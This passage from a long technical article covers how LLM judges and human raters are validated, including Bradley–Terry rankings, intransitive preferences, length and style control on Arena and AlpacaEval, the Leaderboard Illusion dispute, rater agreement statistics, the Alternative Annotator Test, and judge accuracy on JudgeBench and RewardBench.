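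Human votes have a similar problem. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of votes on Arena up to August 2024 was 1.71 times what it would be if the votes were independent. If that factor applies throughout, intervals that assume independence should be about 30% wider.

### What a single score assumes

If each model has a single score, its results against some opponents determine its expected results against all the others. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes. The predictions were accurate for unrelated models but not for close relatives. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive comparisons, while the prediction from their results against shared opponents was only 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the odds of winning was on average 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which would turn a predicted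 win rate of 70% into 76%.

This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters choose the one with the better details. When two answers have little in common, the vote depends more on the voter's taste. Correcting for this effect moved models by an average of 2.2 Elo points and barely changed the overall order. The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In the team's simulations, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, regardless of the number of votes.

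Cycles are a more serious violation. Suppose a judge picks A over B in 60% of comparisons, B over C in 60%, and C over A in 60%. No three strengths can reproduce these rates, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. The published ranking would show a three-way tie, even though the judge had a clear preference in every pair.

A judge can produce a cycle without misreading any of the answers. Among three answers to the hospital question, A might be the most urgent, B the most thorough and C the clearest. If the judge decides each pair by the difference that stands out most, it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fault would then lie in the criteria, which don't specify how much each quality counts.

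*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Two judges compared the answers of three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every trio. Both judges are obsolete, so the exact rates may not hold today, but current frontier models are also close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles most often when the models were similar.

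Order bias caused many of the cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced the number of cycles by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference. A checklist helped slightly, but asking the judge to reason step by step produced more cycles, as did allowing ties. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that changing the prompt had brought little improvement, and instead filters contradictory preferences out of the judge's training data.

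Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models once they averaged over all 805 instructions and used both answer orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their comparisons with each other, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. Such gaps can change the ranking of closely matched models when every model is compared with the same single opponent.

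### The choice of opponents

Comparing every model with every other soon becomes expensive. With 22 models and 750 questions, it takes 173,250 comparisons. Many tests therefore compare each model only with a single baseline model, which in this example would take about a tenth as many comparisons.

Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking closer to Arena's human ranking. They also propose a tournament that reduces the number of comparisons by matching each new model with opponents near its estimated strength, so a model joining a ranking of 20 needs five opponents.

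Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined what makes a good baseline, using five open judges and Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 750 difficult or creative requests. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the baseline gave a correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818.

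Many comparisons against a very strong baseline don't help rank the other models. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, but two models that both lose to o3 might still differ greatly from each other. Only 45% of comparisons through o3 separated a given pair of models, compared with 61% through the mid-ranked o3 Mini. To detect a 55% win rate, a researcher would therefore need 1,372 requests with o3 as the baseline or 1,012 with o3 Mini, and Arena-Hard has too few for either. A very weak baseline has the same problem because the other models nearly all beat it.

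The baseline mattered at least as much as the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.181, while switching from the worst baseline to the best raised it by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. The study recommends a baseline from the middle of the group under comparison, so a ranking of frontier models needs a frontier model as its baseline. With only two or three models, there is no reason to use an outside baseline, because judging every pair directly takes no more comparisons.

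Even without a baseline, a model's rank depends on which other models are included. In an invented example, each pair of models is compared 100 times. A beats B by 55 to 45, A and C win 50 each, and B beats C by 70 to 30. A has 105 wins and B has 115, so the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 23 Elo points ahead, although A won their direct comparisons. Without C, the same results between A and B put A about 35 points ahead.

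Public rankings constantly add and remove models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena had retired many models without telling their developers, and argues that this made the ranking less reliable. Arena, then called LMArena, later published ranking code that reweights the votes to treat models with few comparisons fairly, but reweighting can't supply missing comparisons.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

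If long, neatly formatted answers win more often, a ranking partly measures length and formatting. The next step is to estimate that effect and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena did this under the name "style control". It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

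Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes, and the program fits it together with the strengths. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths *s*. For length, *z* is a rescaled version of

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens double a 20-token answer but hardly change one of 500.

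Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the others were 0.031 or less. An advantage of one unit on the rescaled length measure multiplied the odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.249</sup>, or about 1.28, which is equivalent to 43 Elo points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

AlpacaEval has a similar adjustment for verdicts by a model judge. It compares each model *m* with a fixed baseline *b*. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict the judge's preference on instruction *x* from three terms:

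$$\ln \frac{P(m \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } m)} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{SD}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\delta_x$$

The first term is the general difference between the models. The second is the effect of length, where *ℓ* is the length of an answer and SD is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so each further paragraph adds less to this effect. The third term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, *δ*<sub>x</sub>. After fitting all three, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate what it would have been with answers of equal length.

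The researchers tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed and comparing those answers with its ordinary ones. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed without the adjustment, and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Both teams recognise that if a model's answers are long because they contain more useful material, the regression may attribute part of their quality to length and remove it from the model's score. Whether extra length is a fault depends on the question, and researchers can't determine that by regression. The result also depends on which features they include. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

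Researchers can add other terms in the same way. When Arena added terms for emoji and emotional tone, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the drier Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes terms introduced in May 2026 to correct for two biases in votes from a new source. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model made by the same company. A judge-based ranking could also include a term for order bias. But an adjustment that works for one kind of question may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena dropped style control from its ranking of models with web search, because style affected those votes differently.

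### When the ranking hides the noise

All these methods depend on the verdicts measuring what the researcher intended. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this assumption on Arena-Hard Auto, an earlier version of Arena-Hard with 500 questions. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model. For each pair, they gave a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

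If a judge follows its criteria, its verdicts on the five criteria should largely predict its overall verdict. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the five verdicts and a more flexible formula that let the criteria interact. They calculated how much of the variation in overall verdicts the better formula left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained, without reasoning | Unexplained, with reasoning |
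|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | not applicable |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | not applicable |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

The title calls this noise, which somewhat overstates it. The instructions told the judges to reconsider the weight of each criterion for every question. A judge that sensibly gave safety more weight for a medical question than for a poem, for example, would leave some variation unexplained. DeepSeek-R1-32B also often failed to give a readable score. In the worst set of tests, 40% of its scores were unreadable, and the researchers recorded these as "no preference". But these explanations can hardly account for all of a 90% gap, and reading only the rubric would have given someone a poor idea of what this judge rewarded.

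A second test measured whether the judges could tell the criteria apart. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a model that scored well on style nearly always scored well on correctness too. This may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably does badly on everything. The correlations might be lower among models of similar quality, but they are a reason not to treat five scores as five independent findings.

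The researchers then converted the verdicts to Elo scores by the test's usual method, which counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a slight one. The weighted sum now explained 99.8% of the variation. The fit improved even though no judge had become more consistent, because a ranking has only one score per model and averaging over hundreds of questions cancels most of the variation between verdicts. A ranking is meant to cancel some of that variation, but readers can't tell from the smooth result that the individual verdicts departed so far from the criteria.

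More verdicts don't help with this. If a judge ignores the content and picks the longer answer 55% of the time, and X always writes the longer answer, 10,000 independent comparisons will put X about 35 Elo points ahead, with a 95% interval from 28 to 42. The interval is narrow because the bias is steady. Feuer and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a judge can distinguish the criteria before publishing a ranking based on them. For the hospital question, a researcher could write an answer that puts the urgent phone calls first but leaves out most of the aftercare, and see whether the judge rates it high for urgency and low for completeness.

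## Human raters and how far they agree

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, so the test is only as reliable as the human verdicts. Some raters are volunteers who vote online in large numbers, and others are specialists paid by the hour. Raters in both groups disagree among themselves, and not always because someone made a mistake.

### Voting on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. A visitor types in any question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for one answer or for a tie, and then the site reveals the models' names. Arena counts only votes cast before the names appear, and it draws a new pair of models after each vote.

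Nobody selects the voters or their questions. One advantage is that the voter is usually the person who wanted the answer. Someone who asks the hospital question knows the flat, the mother and how much help the family can give. But that person votes after only reading the two plans, days before either can be tested on Friday, and may have no way of telling whether a medical claim is true.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that visitors to Arena had submitted more than 10 million votes by June 2026. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, a page on an investor-research site, gives 82 million for the same month. The two figures may measure different things.

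Even with so many votes, the best models score close together. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501. A lead of 26 points means winning about 54% of the votes that aren't ties. In September, according to IT之家, the top two models were 2 points apart. One had 27,189 votes and a margin of error of 5 points, and the other had 72,099 votes and a margin of 4. A new model's score can be much less precise. Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, which gives a margin of about 22 points if its opponents are well matched.

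Arena also sells a service that tells AI companies how their models do with its users. Constantin reports that the customers include the laboratories Arena ranks, and that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Payment can't easily influence individual votes, because voters don't know whose answer they are reading. But Arena decides which models appear, how often they appear, and which scores it publishes, and its critics had objected to those decisions before the paid service existed.

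### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million Arena votes on 243 models. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, so they had both an interest in the outcome and first-hand experience. The paper's main complaint was that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, it found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

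Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a company enters ten copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 11 points. The best score will be, on average, about 17 points above the model's true score, or about 22 points above it with 27 copies. If the versions really differ, the company gains more, but part of the gain is genuine because it has found the version that voters like best.

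The researchers tried this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap is unremarkable given margins of about 20 points on each score. This supports the complaint, because a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper is less clear about how much a company could gain in general. In one passage it reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions.

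A second complaint was that some companies get more data from Arena than others. Companies that run their own models see the questions Arena's visitors ask them, and models from Google and OpenAI took part in an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all comparisons, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, whose questions come from Arena, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

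LMArena defended most of its practice in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company may test several versions of a model before release and that the bias from choosing among them "vanishes rapidly". There is good reason to expect this, because the company can't select the votes that arrive after release, and those votes pull a lucky score back down. LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly, and a later version of its policy added a mark for scores where more than ten models had been in private testing at once. It argued that early testing also benefits the public because visitors get to try new models sooner.

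The reply deals fairly well with luck, at least for models that keep collecting votes, but less well with tuning a model to please Arena's voters, since new voters of the same kind will favor the same tuning. This happened with Llama 4. The version Meta entered differed from the one it released and was, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the ranking and tightened its rules. The critics had also asked Arena to publish the score of every private version. Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use or soon will, so the scores of versions that a company abandons are still not published.

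Researchers often validate a model judge by checking whether its ranking matches Arena's. A close match shows that the judge favors the kinds of answers that Arena's voters like, including kinds that companies have learned to produce to please them.

### What experts cost and how far they agree

An expert can catch a false medical claim that an ordinary voter misses, but experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and some labelling tasks take several hours. At that rate, having three oncologists each spend half an hour on each of 100 pairs of answers would cost $75,000.

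Unell and colleagues reduce the cost of expert labels by choosing more carefully which items the experts read. Several other models first score every item, which is cheap, and the researcher measures how closely the judge agrees with them over the whole set. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where that agreement is closest to its level in the whole set. The experts label only this subset. In the team's tests, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. The method relies on the assumption that a subset typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people.

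Experts, like model judges, need to compare answers without model names and in a varied order. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own, because a rater who has seen it is no longer an independent check. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, some raters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's explanation.

Even careful experts disagree a good deal. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) collects ten datasets in which several people labelled the same items. The table shows the five where raters chose between categories. Fleiss's kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

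| Task | Raters | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | 0.74 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 trained raters | 79% | 0.57 |
| Emotional support in chatbot answers to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 69% | 0.53 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 66% | 0.49 |
| How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 33% | 0.26 |

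The task seems to matter more than the raters' qualifications. Crowd workers agree about restaurant reviews because a comment like "the soup was cold" leaves little room for disagreement, whereas mental health experts have to decide whether a reply is sensitive enough. The pattern was similar when raters gave scores. Experts grading summaries on a five-point scale differed by half a point on average, and their scores correlated at 0.74. The correlation was 0.77 for trained raters who examined photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma.

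Agreement falls further when raters are asked which answer they prefer or what they think is right. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be interpreted much like kappa. Alpha was 0.28 for MultiPref, a collection of preferences between chatbot answers, and 0.38 for Scruples, in which people judge who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes. The diary question is of that kind, so a researcher who asks five thoughtful people to compare two answers to it should expect a split vote. For preferences between computer-generated voices, alpha was 0.01, which leaves a judge almost no shared preference to learn.

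### Error and reasonable disagreement

A split vote can mean several things. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the diary question. Answer A advises leaving the diary closed, and answer B explains when reading it would be acceptable. Sixty people choose A and 40 choose B. The table gives three explanations, each of which would produce these votes.

| Why 40 people chose B | Is a judge that chooses B wrong? |
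|---|---|
| They misread an answer, and would choose A after a careful reading | Yes |
| They apply a different standard, by which only B is acceptable | Only by the standard of the other 60 |
| All 100 find either choice reasonable, and 40 happened to pick B | No |

The usual practice is to take the majority verdict, A, as the ground-truth label and mark the judge wrong in all three cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, set out what this leaves out. They distinguish two ways of asking. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one option. With a response set, the rater marks every option that seems reasonable, such as "A" and "tie" but not "B". Their model of a forced-choice vote is

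$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here *θ* describes the response sets that people would give if they always read carefully. *E* is a table of error rates that turns those careful opinions into the ones people report. *F* gives the probability that someone who finds several options reasonable will pick each of them. The researcher sees only *O*, the final votes, and wants to know *θ*.

Inferring *θ* from *O* requires knowing *E* and *F*, which the votes alone can't determine, as the 60–40 example shows. Researchers can get some of this information by collecting judgments differently. If the same raters reread the answers more carefully and many change their minds, error explains part of the split. Letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable distinguishes those who reject B from those who picked A but would also accept B. A tie option helps less than it seems to, because thinking two answers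 are equally good is different from seeing a case for either.

Guerdan and colleagues showed that how raters are asked to respond can change which judge looks best. Five commercial models rated whether online comments were toxic, a question on which reasonable people differ. The judge ranked best by the usual validation methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one the team chose by allowing for several acceptable ratings. When more than one rating seemed acceptable, people and models tended to pick differently, and forced choice made this look like disagreement about the comments. The experiment covered only labels for single texts, but pairwise comparisons of long answers give raters at least as many reasons to hesitate, so the problem probably applies there too, though its size could differ.

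When raters' standards differ, an average can hide whose standard the judge matches. Omar and colleagues studied DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The dataset records each rater's age, education, gender and race. Four models were acceptable substitutes for a rater drawn from the whole pool. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models failed among Latino and Latina raters.

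### The Alternative Annotator Test

If experts agree with each other only 66% of the time, a model that agrees with them equally often might be as good as another expert. Calderon and colleagues formalized this idea in the Alternative Annotator Test, which tests whether a researcher who needs one more rater could use the model instead of hiring a person.

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
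2. The researcher sets one person aside; call her Anna. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with Anna, and what share agree with the judge.
3. The judge's score, *ρ*<sub>judge</sub>, is the proportion of items on which it matches the others at least as well as Anna does. Anna's score, *ρ*<sub>Anna</sub>, is the proportion on which she matches them at least as well as the judge does. Items on which they do equally well count for both.
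4. A statistical test checks whether *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> is reliably greater than *ρ*<sub>Anna</sub> − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained raters and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

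In an invented example with 100 pairs of answers, the judge matches the other raters better than Anna does on 20 pairs, worse on 25 and equally well on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.75 and Anna scores 0.80. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to be reliably above 0.60. It passes, because a judge exactly at that threshold would do this well by chance only about 1.4% of the time. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.70, and 100 pairs are too few to show that the judge is above it. If the other raters' results look like Anna's, the same verdicts therefore pass with the 0.2 allowance used for experts and fail with the 0.1 allowance used for crowd workers.

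The allowance for lower quality is the most debatable part of the method. In the study's data, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance exceeded 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Expensive human raters justify accepting some loss of quality, but researchers have to decide how much by weighing money and risk, because it can't be settled statistically. They should fix the allowance before they see the results and explain their choice.

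Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on their ten datasets. Besides the tasks already mentioned, the datasets covered star ratings for restaurants, the quality of prompts and descriptions of abstract shapes. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. When the prompt included four worked examples, at least one model also passed on a ninth, the grading of summaries.

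The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbots' answers. On 77% of items, GPT-4o matched the remaining experts at least as well as the excluded expert did, but it still didn't pass because the experts' own scores were also high. The dataset is a weak basis for a conclusion because it has only 120 items and about two experts per item, so excluding one expert often left only one other for comparison.

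Results also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, every model tested could stand in for a human on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the answers to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. A researcher who wants a judge to rate both usefulness and nuance should therefore test it on each separately.

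### Newer models and scattered raters

The original test needs the same people to label every item, so it can't be used with crowds like Arena's. Omar and colleagues, including all three designers of the original test, removed this requirement in November 2026. For each item, their version draws three human labels at random, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether disagreement among the three rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

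The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each model, the figure was 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17. These models still failed often, although they are much stronger than those of 2024.

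On the two datasets closest to this subject, replacing one human rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33 for preferences between chatbot answers, and from 0.38 to 0.45 for moral judgments of anecdotes. Its verdicts were closer to the raters' consensus than a typical rater's were. GPT-5.6 Luna lowered alpha slightly on both datasets. On a dataset about persuasion, every model lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 or less, and none passed.

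Passing the test means little if the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because there was almost no agreement left for it to lower. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. The original test has a related weakness, since a researcher could make a judge look good by hiring careless raters. Both teams ask researchers to publish the level of human agreement along with the test result.

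### When everyone misses the same error

Both tests treat agreement among people as a sign of quality. Omar and colleagues could check this against an answer key for one dataset, a set of small photographs of things such as cats and lorries, which people label correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where people are nearly always right.

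The test can't work where the experts are wrong together. Suppose three experts compare 100 pairs of answers to questions like the hospital one. In 20 pairs, all three overlook a dangerous medication mistake in the more polished answer and choose it. On the other 80, they are unanimous and right. A judge that catches every mistake agrees with them on 80 pairs, so it scores 0.80, while each expert scores 1.00. The gap equals the full allowance for experts, so the judge fails. A judge that overlooks the same 20 mistakes scores 1.00 and passes.

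This follows from how the test defines success. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a judge gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority's verdict. Correcting the majority's mistakes therefore can't raise a judge's score and may lower it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their version of the test, which can't detect errors that people and the model share. Shared errors are quite likely, because models learn from human writing and often from human preferences, and a fluent, confident answer can mislead people and models alike.

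Finding such errors takes evidence from outside the group. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for cases where a researcher trusts one expert's labels. It compares the judge with less qualified raters to see which comes closer to the expert, which exposes mistakes the raters make but the expert doesn't. To check for mistakes the expert might also make, a researcher can insert a known error, such as a wrong dose, into a good answer and see whether the raters and the judge notice it.

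## How often model judges are right, and how often they change their verdict

Human raters can all miss the same mistake, so a judge's agreement with them doesn't show how often it is right. A more reliable test uses pairs of answers for which an answer key shows which answer is correct. Norman and colleagues used both kinds of test in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges made by nine companies on three sets of answer pairs, MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

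### What counts as correct

On MT-Bench, a verdict is correct if it matches a human vote. The study used 2,391 comparisons that people had voted on in 2023.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong according to an answer key. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge's preference for one model's style can't decide the verdict. The questions are difficult ones that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics problems and 42 on programming tasks.

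*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has about 3,000 pairs of answers, nearly half of them on mathematics or code. It labels one answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected", for reasons that depend on the category.

| Category | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Comes from a much stronger model or has a much higher rating | Comes from a weaker model or has a low rating |
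| Hard chat | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but answers a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | A correct solution or working code | A wrong solution or code with a bug |

For questions like the hospital and diary ones, only MT-Bench comes close, and it has nothing but votes to go by.

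### How the 21 judges did

The table shows ten of the judges, ordered by kappa (agreement beyond chance) on JudgeBench. The last column gives raw agreement with the answer key, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | RewardBench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.898 | 0.841 | 96.4% |
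| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 | 0.871 | 0.782 | 92.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.834 | 0.715 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.879 | 0.606 | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.545 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 | 0.798 | 0.372 | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.616 | 0.289 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.769 | 0.283 | 66.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 | 0.679 | 0.271 | 65.6% |

On JudgeBench, the best judges were right about 19 times in 20 and the worst about two times in three. On MT-Bench, all the judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511. The range is probably this narrow because people disagree so much about those answers. Two human raters reached a kappa of only about 0.45 in 2023, which leaves little room for a better judge to score higher.

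The judges' ranking changes a lot between sets. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between at least one pair of sets. Many of these moves mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, and the paper gives no margins of error. But Llama's fall is too large to dismiss, and anyone who chose it for its MT-Bench rank would have a judge that picks the wrong answer in a third of JudgeBench pairs.

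The high scores are all for judging JudgeBench answers that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, so a judge that catches 96% of GPT-4o's mistakes may catch far fewer of a current frontier model's. Tan and colleagues built a second set from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o. Claude's own accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% on this set, and GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 56.6% to 53.9%.

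Tan and colleagues also scored more strictly than Norman and colleagues, showing each pair in both orders and counting a judge as wrong if it contradicted itself. This probably partly explains why GPT-4o scored 56.6% in their test and 66.7% in the newer one. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which is too harsh, because a judge that guessed afresh each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time.

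### Judging without reasoning

To make conditions comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, or limited it to 128 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their table of settings lists no such restriction for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-OSS-120B, so their good JudgeBench results (0.715 and 0.687) may be partly due to reasoning that the other judges couldn't use.

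Most of the frontier judges would probably do better on questions with a checkable answer if reasoning were turned on. In tests by Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench with low reasoning and 80.9% with high. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a Qwen 3.5 model with only 4 billion parameters reached 84.0% with reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.6 without it, but took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on Chinese legal questions, also found that reasoning usually made judges more accurate. The 2026 figures for the frontier judges are therefore best read as results for quick verdicts.

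### How much of the agreement is chance

Ties probably explain about half of the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to chance. Their appendices list MT-Bench as a three-way choice between A, B and a tie, which suggests that kappa includes the ties that raw agreement leaves out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has a raw agreement of 84.9% without ties and a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement is one third, that kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67.4% with ties included. Including ties would then account for about 17.5 points of the 34-point gap between the two measures, and correcting for chance would account for about 16.

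The paper's explanation for the smaller gaps on the other two sets also has a problem. It attributes MT-Bench's large gap to high chance agreement, but chance agreement is lowest there. If verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is a third with three possible verdicts and a half with two. RewardBench has no tied labels, and the formula works nearly as expected there: Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and the study reports 0.90.

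### Order bias

Norman and colleagues measured order bias on MT-Bench, with 0 meaning that each position won equally often. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer or more expensive models weren't always less biased, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013.

The researchers also counted how often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Repeatability in the table is the agreement between identical runs, with a maximum of 1.

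| Judge | Order bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swapping, MT-Bench | Flip rate after swapping, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 0.916 |
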